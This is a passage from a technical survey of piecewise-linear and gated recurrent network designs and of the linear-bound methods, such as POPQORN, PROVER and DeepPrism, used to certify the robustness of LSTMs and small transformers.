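to the gate's total, where sgn(z) is 1 for zero or positive z and −1 for negative z. In small language models trained on children's stories, this gate reached a loss of 1.902, compared with 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for a bilinear layer. These differences are tiny, and a ReLU gate also reached 1.902.

To find patterns in an image classifier that used the new gate, they calculated eigenvectors from the weights as if the layer were bilinear. The strongest ones had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a real bilinear network, but this similarity does not guarantee accurate outputs. Between z = 1 and z = 4, a bilinear gate's value would quadruple, while the new gate's value rises only from about 0.66 to 1.33 and never exceeds 2. The sum of squares therefore no longer equals the layer's output. Calculating the difference on real inputs would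 show how much of the network's behaviour the patterns explain.

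## Recurrent networks designed to stay linear in pieces

One can design a network to have exact linear pieces instead of approximating a gated network after training. A gated product is normally linear only where one of its factors is constant. Designers can meet this condition by restricting gates to the values 0 and 1 or by letting each gate depend only on a discrete token, or they can remove the gates.

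### Gates that are only open or shut

Suppose we replace an LSTM's sigmoids with step functions, so that a gate is 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise. We also replace tanh with the piecewise-linear version used earlier.

The layer-by-layer argument behind OpenBox then applies to each time step in turn. Once linear inequalities have fixed which gates are open and which segment each activation function is on, every product is a linear function multiplied by 0 or 1, so the memory and the output are linear. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its pieces are convex polytopes in the space of whole input sequences.

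Unlike a ReLU network, this network can be discontinuous. In the earlier one-unit LSTM, the output was a cubic polynomial between −1 and 1. If the input and output gates instead open only when x + 0.5 is positive, the output is 0 below −0.5, x between −0.5 and 1, and 1 above that. At x = −0.5, it jumps from 0 to −0.5. A ReLU unit has no jump because its signal is zero at the point where it switches.

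The jumps limit what the linear coefficients can explain. In the Moneybag game, a gate that is exactly 0 or 1 would give the Moneybag a coefficient of zero within every piece, even though the whole reward depends on it. Its effect would appear only in the inequalities that define the pieces, so an explanation would have to include those inequalities.

### How close trained gates come to 0 and 1

A step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradient training cannot adjust the gate's weights. Sigmoid gates might still end up close to 0 or 1 without being forced to. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) tested this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, using character-level language models trained on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. They counted a gate as saturated if its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and plotted how often each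 gate was in either range.

In a three-layer LSTM, the upper two layers contained nearly binary gates, while the first layer's gates mostly took intermediate values. Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, but none was consistently below 0.1. No output gate was consistently open or shut.

A gate that is saturated in this sense can still respond substantially to changes in its input. When a sigmoid's output is 0.9, its slope is 0.09, over a third of its maximum. Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells with open forget gates as nearly perfect integrators, but how well they integrate depends on how close the gates are to 1. After a hundred steps, a gate of 0.99 keeps 37% of a contribution, while a gate of 0.9 keeps almost nothing.

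Li, He and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* that most input and forget gate values in a translation LSTM were in the middle of the range. The two results are compatible, because Li's team examined only the decoder's first layer.

To push these gates towards 0 and 1, they added noise during training:

gate = sigm((s + ln U − ln(1 − U))/0.9),

where s is the gate's total and U is a random number between 0 and 1. If s = 0, values of 0.1 and 0.9 for U give gates of 0.08 and 0.92, so the gate is unreliable. If s = 5, they give 0.96 and almost exactly 1. Training can therefore make a gate more reliable by moving its total away from zero.

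The table compares this method with ordinary training and with a "sharpened" sigmoid, which divides the total by 0.2 without adding noise.

| Task | Ordinary | Sharpened | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) | 57.3 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| German to English, BLEU (higher is better) | 31.00 | 29.73 | 31.95 |
| English to German, BLEU (higher is better) | 21.89 | 21.64 | 22.43 |

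The near-binary gates did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly. However, noise can reduce overfitting, so the improvement may not come from the binary values. After training with noise, most input gates in the translation model were close to 1, and the forget gates were close to either 0 or 1. The forget gates were low mainly at conjunctions, punctuation and clause boundaries, where discarding old content makes sense.

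Li and colleagues also rounded and clipped the weights that compute these gates. On German-to-English translation, this reduced the ordinary model's score from 31.00 to 21.97, but the noisy model's only from 31.95 to 31.44. The frozen-gate map omits the gates' response to changes in their totals, so its slopes should also be more accurate when that response is this small.

The resulting network is still not piecewise linear. Its tanh functions are smooth, its input and forget gates are only close to 0 or 1, and its output gates are ordinary sigmoids. Li and colleagues left the output gates unchanged because also pushing them towards 0 and 1 reduced performance.

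### A separate matrix for every token

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the activation functions and gave each token its own matrix and bias vector. If W(t) and b(t) belong to the token at step t, the state is

h(t) = W(t) h(t−1) + b(t).

The network looks up W(t) in a finite table, so no continuous change in the input can alter it. Substituting the formula into itself gives, after three tokens,

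h(3) = b(3) + W(3)b(2) + W(3)W(2)b(1) + W(3)W(2)W(1)h(0).

The network computes its scores for the next token as Rh + r, where R is a matrix and r a bias. The contribution of token s to the scores at step t is therefore

R W(t) W(t−1) … W(s+1) b(s).

These contributions, together with r and the term for the starting state, add up exactly to the scores before softmax. An LSTM's unrolled memory has a similar form, but its term for "favorite" included the effect of "used to be my". Here b(s) depends on only one token, and the matrices in its contribution depend only on later tokens.

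This network can represent negation, which a single linear update cannot. Suppose its state has two entries, a sentiment score and a flag, both starting at 0. "Not" sets the flag to 1. "Good" adds 1 to the score and subtracts twice the flag, while "bad" subtracts 1 and adds twice the flag. Both then reset the flag to 0. Each word applies a fixed matrix and bias to the state.

| Text | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of the other word | Score |
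|---|---|---|---|
| good | | 1 | 1 |
| not good | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| bad | | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The sum is exact, but it assigns the whole interaction to the earlier word. "Good" contributes 1 whatever comes before it, while the contribution of "not" depends on what follows. This convention comes from the network's reading order, and it is no more correct than dividing the interaction between the two words.

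Foerster and colleagues used these contributions to explain the predictions of a model of Wikipedia text with 27 possible characters. After "annual reve", the model predicted "n", as in "revenue". Without the contributions from "annual", it would have predicted "r", as in "reverse". On average, contributions faded quickly over the first ten characters or so and more slowly after that. The researchers could also combine the characters of each word into one contribution, because a series of linear steps is linear.

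In a simpler task, a network with 35 state entries had to track how deeply two kinds of brackets were nested. A change of coordinates showed that the matrices stored each count as a position along a line, and each bracket moved the position by one. The network used only 24 dimensions. Activation functions would prevent this change of coordinates because their effect depends on the coordinates in which the network applies them.

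The next table compares the network's losses with those of LSTMs, where lower is better. Losses are in bits per character, except in the fourth row, where they are in bits per pair of characters.

| Data | Number of weights | Input-switched network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia characters | 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Wikipedia characters | 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Wikipedia characters | 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 |
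| Wikipedia character pairs | 1.3 million | 3.55 | 3.4 |
| Billion Word Benchmark | 41 and 44 million | 1.36 | 1.1 |

A network with one matrix for all characters reached only 3.1 on the Wikipedia characters, whatever its size, so the switching is essential. Switching also explains the weaker results with more tokens. Nearly all the weights in the largest Wikipedia model were in its 27 matrices, each 216 by 216. A word vocabulary typically has on the order of 50,000 tokens, which would require 2.3 billion weights at the same matrix size.

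With continuous inputs, the network can't look up its matrices in a table and must compute W(t) from x(t). Foerster and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest factorised tensors or an additional network that produces the weights. Either approach brings back multiplication between inputs, because W(t) then varies continuously with x(t) and multiplies a state that depends on earlier inputs. If W(t) and b(t) are linear in x(t), the state after t steps is a polynomial of degree t in the inputs. It is still linear in any one input when the others are fixed, so the effect of changing a single input is exactly linear, but the effect of changing two together is not.

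The same problem arises inside a deep language model. Its first layer receives vectors from a finite list of tokens, but later layers receive vectors that depend on the context, so they cannot use a table.

### Recurrent networks without gates

A recurrent network with ReLU units and no gates is piecewise linear, but it can have an enormous number of pieces. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reduce this number by applying ReLU to only a few entries of the state. Their co-author Daniel Durstewitz's group mainly uses such networks to reconstruct the rules behind measured time series. The update is

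z(t) = A z(t−1) + W φ(z(t−1)) + h,

where the state z has M entries, A and W are matrices and h is a constant vector. The function φ applies ReLU to P of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

The signs of those P entries determine the linear piece, so there are 2^P pieces. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes the sequence of sign patterns as a symbolic record of how the system moves between them. Within a piece, φ(z) = Dz for a fixed diagonal matrix D of 0s and 1s, and the fixed point, if there is exactly one, is

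z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h,

where I is the identity matrix. We then only need to check that z* lies in the piece for which we calculated it. For example, the one-entry network z → 0.5z − ReLU(z) + 1 has slope −0.5 for positive z and slope 0.5 otherwise. The positive piece gives z* = 2/3, which is a real fixed point. The other piece gives z* = 2, which is positive and therefore outside that piece, so it isn't one.

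This calculation does not require the thresholds that researchers use to find slow points in LSTMs and GRUs. The pieces are also part of the network itself, unlike those of a switching model fitted to a trained network. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) uses exact fixed points to find the boundary between states that lead to different choices in a two-choice task. It also analyses a related piecewise-linear network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, and finds boundaries that agree well with those of the original equations.

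*The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses a much larger almost-linear network for Lorenz-96, another chaotic benchmark. The table shows the sizes in these two papers.

| Task | State entries | ReLU entries | Possible pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice decision | 15 | 6 | 64 |
| Voltage of a cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | 64 |
| Lorenz-96, 20 observed variables | 100 | 50 | about 10^15 |

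The researchers chose these sizes, so smaller ones might also work, and a trajectory may visit only some of the pieces. Still, the last row shows that an almost-linear design can have many pieces.

Brenner and colleagues report that their networks recovered the known minimal piecewise-linear descriptions of the Lorenz-63 and Rössler systems from data alone. "Minimal" here refers to topology, meaning the way trajectories loop and return, which a description can preserve without matching the equations' values everywhere. A few linear pieces cannot match the Lorenz-63 equations closely over a wide area, because the equations, as *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives them, contain the products x₁x₂ and x₁x₃.

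Networks without gates can also learn to act as if they had them. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, identified gating within mostly linear dynamics. A simple construction shows how this is possible. The function

ReLU(s + 10g − 10)

equals s when g = 1 and 0 when g = 0, for any signal s between 0 and 10. It reproduces a binary gate exactly without multiplying anything. But at g = 0.5 and s = 3 it gives 0, whereas a true product gives 1.5. One ReLU unit can therefore switch a signal on and off, but scaling the signal by a varying amount takes many pieces.

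### Gates that depend on the input or on the state

Several of these designs prevent the past from influencing how the network processes a new input. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, studied the cost of this restriction in state-space models. In their simplest model, the state x is a single number, u is the input and δ is a gate between 0 and 1:

x(k) = (1 + δ(k)A) x(k−1) + δ(k) u(k).

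An input-gated model computes δ(k) from the current input, as Mamba does. A state-gated model computes it from the previous state, much as RUDDER's simplified LSTM computes its input gate from earlier outputs. With a finite vocabulary, the input-gated model is an input-switched network with one state entry. Each token has a fixed slope and constant, so the contributions of past tokens again add up exactly.

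The researchers compared the models on an induction task. A trigger token T appears once in the sequence and again at the end, and the model must recall the token that followed the first T. They proved that an input-gated model with one state entry fails even when there are only two other tokens, A and B, and the sequences have length five. The proof assumes that all slopes are between −1 and 1 and that the model chooses its answer by comparing the final state with a threshold.

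Let A change the state x to ax + p and B change it to cx + q, and let β be the state after the first trigger. Three possible sequences give these states just before the final trigger.

| Sequence | Correct answer | State before the final trigger |
|---|---|---|
| T A A B T | A | a²cβ + c(1 + a)p + q |
| T A B A T | A | a²cβ + (1 + ac)p + aq |
| T B A A T | B | a²cβ + (1 + a)p + a²q |

The third state equals −a times the first plus (1 + a) times the second. If a is between −1 and 0, both multipliers are non-negative and add up to 1, so the third state is a weighted average (a convex combination) of the other two. The final trigger applies the same linear function to all three, which preserves the average. Its output for the state that should mean B therefore lies between its outputs for the two states that should mean A, so no threshold can separate B from A.

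Suppose A computes 1 − 0.5x, B computes 0.5x − 1 and T computes 0.5x + 2, and x starts at 0. The two A sequences end at 1.75 and 2.75, and the B sequence ends at 2.25.

If c is negative or zero, swapping A and B gives the same result. If both slopes are positive, −a is negative and the combination is no longer an average, so the proof uses five sequences instead. When all three slopes are ½, the weights are as follows.

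| Correct answer | Sequences and weights |
|---|---|
| A | T A B B T (3/7), B B T A T (1/7), B A T A T (3/7) |
| B | B A T B T (4/7), T B A A T (3/7) |

The weighted average of the final states is the same in both rows. If a threshold separated the A states from the B states, the averages would be on opposite sides of it, so they could not be equal.

A state-gated model with one state entry can solve the task for any vocabulary size and sequence length. Zattra and colleagues set A = −1 and δ(k) = sigm(x(k−1)), so the gate determines how far the state moves towards the input. They give ordinary tokens negative values and the trigger a very large positive value. The next table uses one set of values from their construction, with a starting state of −10.

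| Token | Input | Gate | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger | 3.27 million | 0.000045 | 138 |
| Token to remember | −22 | almost 1 | −22 |
| Another token | −23 | about 3 × 10^−10 | −22 |
| Final trigger | 3.27 million | about 3 × 10^−10 | −21.999 |

The first trigger is so large that it opens the gate for the next token. That token then replaces the state and shuts the gate more tightly than before. The construction shows that suitable values exist but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that training can find them or that they work with limited numerical precision.

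The impossibility proof also depends on the state having only one entry. An input-switched network with two entries, a memory and a flag, can solve the same task. The trigger sets the flag to 1. At every other token, the network adds the token's number times the flag to the memory, then resets the flag to 0. Only the token after the first trigger changes the memory, so the final memory holds the right answer. This update requires a matrix that lets the flag affect the memory. The models in the study have diagonal matrices, so their state entries cannot affect one another within a layer.

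Zattra and colleagues also trained larger models, with eight state entries per input feature on the two artificial tasks and two per feature on handwritten digits. The induction task used 1,024 tokens and sequences of length 128. In the copying task, the model had to reproduce five items in order while ignoring blank tokens. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Task | Bias in the gate | Input-gated | State-gated | Both |
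|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | no | 0.5% | 83.6% | 99.6% |
| Induction | yes | 0.5% | 32.7% | 99.5% |
| Copying | no | 26.7% | 9.0% | 88.1% |
| Copying | yes | 76.5% | 27.5% | 97.2% |
| Handwritten digits | yes | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.1% |

Input gating suits the copying task because whether to store a token depends mostly on the token itself. On induction, the state-gated model's poor result with a bias seems to be a training problem, because adding the bias after training without one raised its accuracy to 99.4%. Mamba's recurrent core, which is also input-gated, reached only 2.0% on induction, but it was tested without the convolution that lets neighbouring tokens interact in a full Mamba block.

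A model can also move its nonlinearity outside the recurrence. Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* that a linear recurrence followed by a feed-forward network at each position can approximate any sufficiently regular function of a finite sequence. The recurrence stores the whole sequence, and the feed-forward network supplies the nonlinearity. If that network uses ReLU, the complete model is piecewise linear even for continuous inputs. However, to store arbitrary real inputs exactly, a linear recurrence needs a state with at least as many entries as the sequence has numbers.

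## Enclosing a gated product between linear bounds

Two linear functions can enclose a gated product over a whole region, one from below and one from above, even though the product itself is not linear on any region. Researchers who verify neural networks use such bounds to prove that no small change to an input can alter a prediction. The tangent map is often more accurate close to the input, but it carries no guarantee.

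### Planes above and below a product

Suppose a gate g stays between l and u, and its signal s stays between p and q. Then g − l and s − p are never negative, so their product isn't either:

(g − l)(s − p) ≥ 0, which rearranges to gs ≥ pg + ls − lp.

The right-hand side is linear in g and s, so its graph is a plane, and it never rises above the product. Three other pairs of differences give three more planes. The four bounds are the McCormick inequalities, shown here with an example where g is in [0.2, 0.8] and s is in [−1, 1].

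| Bound on gs | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least | pg + ls − lp | −g + 0.2s + 0.2 |
| At least | qg + us − uq | g + 0.8s − 0.8 |
| At most | pg + us − up | −g + 0.8s + 0.8 |
| At most | qg + ls − lq | g + 0.2s − 0.2 |

At the centre of the box, where g = 0.5 and s = 0, the product is 0, both lower planes give −0.3 and both upper planes give 0.3. If we use the closer plane on each side at every point, this error of 0.3 is the largest anywhere in the box. It equals the width of the gate's range times the width of the signal's range, divided by four, so halving both ranges, to [0.35, 0.65] and [−0.5, 0.5], cuts it to 0.075.

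A single plane can be much further from the product. The first lower plane is exact when g = 0.2 or s = −1, but at the opposite corner it gives −0.4 when the product is 0.8. The methods below pass only one plane on each side through the network, so the choice of plane matters. The two lower planes and their average, 0.5s − 0.3, all have an average error of 0.3 over the box. Which one is best depends on what the network does with the product next. The table shows the lower bound each one gives for three possible next steps, along with the bound from the ranges of the separate terms alone.

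| Next step | True minimum | Ranges only | First plane | Second plane | Average plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gs + g | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| gs − 0.8s | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| gs − 0.5s | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

Each plane is exact in at least one row, and none is exact in all three.

### POPQORN

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended this approach to LSTMs and GRUs. An LSTM's products have the form sigm(a)·b or sigm(a)·tanh(b), where a is the gate's total. No simple formula gives the best planes for these curved surfaces, so POPQORN searches for them by gradient descent. It then works backwards from a class score:

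1. The score is a weighted sum of products of the output gate and the squashed memory. Replace each product with its upper plane if its weight is positive, or its lower plane if its weight is negative.
2. The result is linear in the output gate's total and the memory. The gate's total is already linear in the current input and the previous output.
3. The memory is a sum of two more gated products. Replace these with planes in the same way.
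4. Repeat for each earlier step until only the inputs remain.

This gives a linear function of the whole input sequence that is at least as large as the score everywhere in the neighbourhood. If every input number can change by up to ε, the function's maximum is its value at the original input plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Swapping the upper and lower planes gives a lower bound on the score. The prediction cannot change if the predicted class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound.

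The planes depend on the ranges of the gate totals and memories. POPQORN finds these ranges by applying the same procedure to each one, starting from the first step. A binary search then finds the certified radius, the largest ε that passes the test.

Ko and colleagues tested LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits in several slices, one per time step. They also ran an attack, which searches for a small change to an image that alters the prediction. The size of the smallest such change lies between the certified radius and the size of the change the attack found. The table gives averages for LSTMs with 32 units.

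| Time steps | Certified radius | Change found by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The certified radius halved between 4 and 14 steps, but the attack did not find smaller changes. The bounds probably became looser, although the attack may also have become less effective. Certifying 1,000 images took about four hours with 4 steps and a day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors.

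### Planes from linear programming

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradient search with a faster calculation in a verifier called PROVER. For a lower plane, PROVER samples 100 points in the box and uses linear programming to find the plane closest to the surface on average without rising above it at any of those points.

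The plane could rise above the surface between the sampled points. The method therefore calculates the largest violation exactly, by checking the corners and every point where the difference between surface and plane has zero slope, and lowers the plane by that amount. For example, suppose a and b both range from −1 to 1, and the candidate lower bound for sigm(a)·tanh(b) is the plane 0.4b − 0.15. The largest violation is at a = −1 and b = 1, where the plane is at 0.25 and the surface is at about 0.205. Lowering the plane by 0.046 makes it a valid lower bound everywhere in the box.

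The closest plane may not be the most useful one, so PROVER can also combine several. It calculates five candidate planes, one from points across the whole box and one from points in each of the four triangles formed by cutting the box along either diagonal. All five are valid over the whole box, so any weighted average of them is too. Gradient descent then adjusts these averaging weights for every product in the network to raise the lower bound on the predicted class's lead.

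On an LSTM with 7 time steps, Ryou and colleagues certified larger changes than POPQORN did, whichever step they perturbed. Certifying an image against changes to the first step took 65 seconds with single planes, 348 with combined planes, and 2,160 with POPQORN. The next table shows the percentage of correctly classified digits they could certify when every pixel could change by up to 0.01.

| Time steps | Units per layer | Layers | Single planes | Combined planes |
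|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 |

For speech classifiers, single planes certified 70% of spoken-digit recordings, which averaged about 15 time steps, against noise of up to −80 decibels, or a ten-thousandth of the signal's peak amplitude. On a harder task with 35 words, combined planes certified 46% at −100 decibels, or a hundred-thousandth of the peak.

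### Splitting the ranges

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits a range in two and bounds each half separately. The verifier certifies the prediction if both halves pass and splits again otherwise. This suits ReLU networks because splitting a unit's range at zero makes the unit linear on each side. Splitting never makes a product linear, but halving one factor's range halves the largest McCormick error.

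*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a version of branch-and-bound that handles products. It looks up good splitting points in a precomputed table, since the middle of a range is often not the best place to split. It chooses which range to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound. An LSTM's memory is often useful to split because it feeds both a tanh and the next step's forget-gate product, so one split can tighten the bounds on both.

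On the 7-step digit LSTM from Ryou and colleagues' study, PROVER certified 63 of 100 images. Shi and colleagues' verifier certified 82 without splitting and 84 with it, and the attack failed on 98. On two 4-step LSTMs for colour photographs, splitting raised the number of certified images from 16 to 20 out of 100 on one and from 9 to 14 on the other. The researchers made these cases hard by removing the images that a simpler method could certify.

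The experiments also included small vision transformers, whose attention layers contain products and whose feed-forward layers use ReLU. The table gives the number of images certified.

| Layers and heads | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting everything | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
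| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Nearly all the improvement came from splitting ReLUs. Also splitting the products and other smooth functions certified only one or two more images per model within the 300-second time limit.

### Flatter planes for LSTMs

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) revisits the choice of planes. Its verifier, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of the gap between the two planes at the centre of the box and how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre. The second term favours flatter planes. The table compares DeepPrism's single planes with PROVER's for pixel changes of up to 0.012.

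| Time steps | Units per layer | Layers | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14% | 53% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to choosing the upper and lower planes together, but the preference for flatter planes is a more likely cause. Their objective is a sum of separate terms for the two planes, and no constraint links the planes, so solving for each one separately would give the same result.

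The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On film reviews it was 84% to 77% at the smallest change tested, and on speech it was usually one to three percentage points. It also nearly disappeared when both verifiers combined several planes. Drawing the candidate planes from more parts of the box helped more. With pixel changes of up to 0.020, using 16 rectangles instead of four triangles raised the share certified from 20% to 64%, while taking less than twice as long.

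### Why the bounds loosen

Errors accumulate because the bounds at one step determine the ranges at the next. If loose bounds make the ranges of both factors in a product 50% too wide, the largest McCormick error becomes 2.25 times as large. That error widens the next memory's range, which loosens the planes for the next forget-gate product. Errors also accumulate across stacked layers, as the results for single planes show.

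The box also introduces error by treating the gate and the signal as independent. If g = 0.5 + 0.3s, the product in the opening example never falls below about −0.21. But the box includes g = 0.8 with s = −1, which cannot occur together, and the better lower plane gives a looser bound of −0.4.

Adding units to a layer increases the running time, but in Ko and colleagues' experiments it did not reduce the share of digits certified. One reason may be that the wider networks were more robust. The average change the attack needed to succeed rose from 0.25 with 32 units to 0.33 with 128.

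In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) try to limit accumulated error by splitting ranges only at the time steps that matter most for the property they want to prove. They report tighter bounds on recurrent networks with ReLU and tanh units.

### Reading importance from certified radii

A certificate shows that no change within a given neighbourhood can alter the prediction, including changes that act through the gates, which the frozen-gate map leaves out. A failed certificate is inconclusive, because the prediction may really change within the neighbourhood or the bounds may be too loose. The planes' coefficients do not measure influence, since in the opening example the signal's coefficient is 0.2 in one valid lower plane and 0.8 in the other.

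Ko and colleagues instead used the radii to judge which words matter. They let one word's vector change at a time and treated a small certified radius as a sign that the prediction is sensitive to that word. Their LSTM sorted questions by the type of answer they ask for. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location.

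These examples are plausible, but the radius also depends on how loose the bounds are, which varies with position. When Ko and colleagues applied the method to pen strokes, later points generally had larger radii, and they suggested that this was because later points influence the digit's shape less. Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern across image slices but attributed it to looser bounds for early slices, whose errors pass through every later step. An early word could therefore seem important only because its bounds are looser. Attacking each word separately would help distinguish the two explanations, because an attack's result does not depend on the planes.

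### The distance from current language models

The same methods apply to attention. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) bounds each multiplication of a query entry by a key entry with linear functions. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives tighter bounds on softmax, which made it possible to certify more images on small attention networks. A SwiGLU unit is also a function of two totals, so one could enclose it between planes. But its gate has no upper limit, so its ranges could become much wider than those of a sigmoid gate.

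Size is the main obstacle. Ryou and colleagues' largest LSTM, which used motion-sensor data to recognise activities such as walking, had four layers of 256 units, or roughly two million weights. Current language models have thousands of times as many and process much longer sequences. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

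The neighbourhoods are also usually too small to cover a word replacement. A neighbourhood would have to include both words' vectors for the replacement to be certified, and the planes are loosest over such wide ranges. If there are only a few possible replacements, running the model on each one is simpler.
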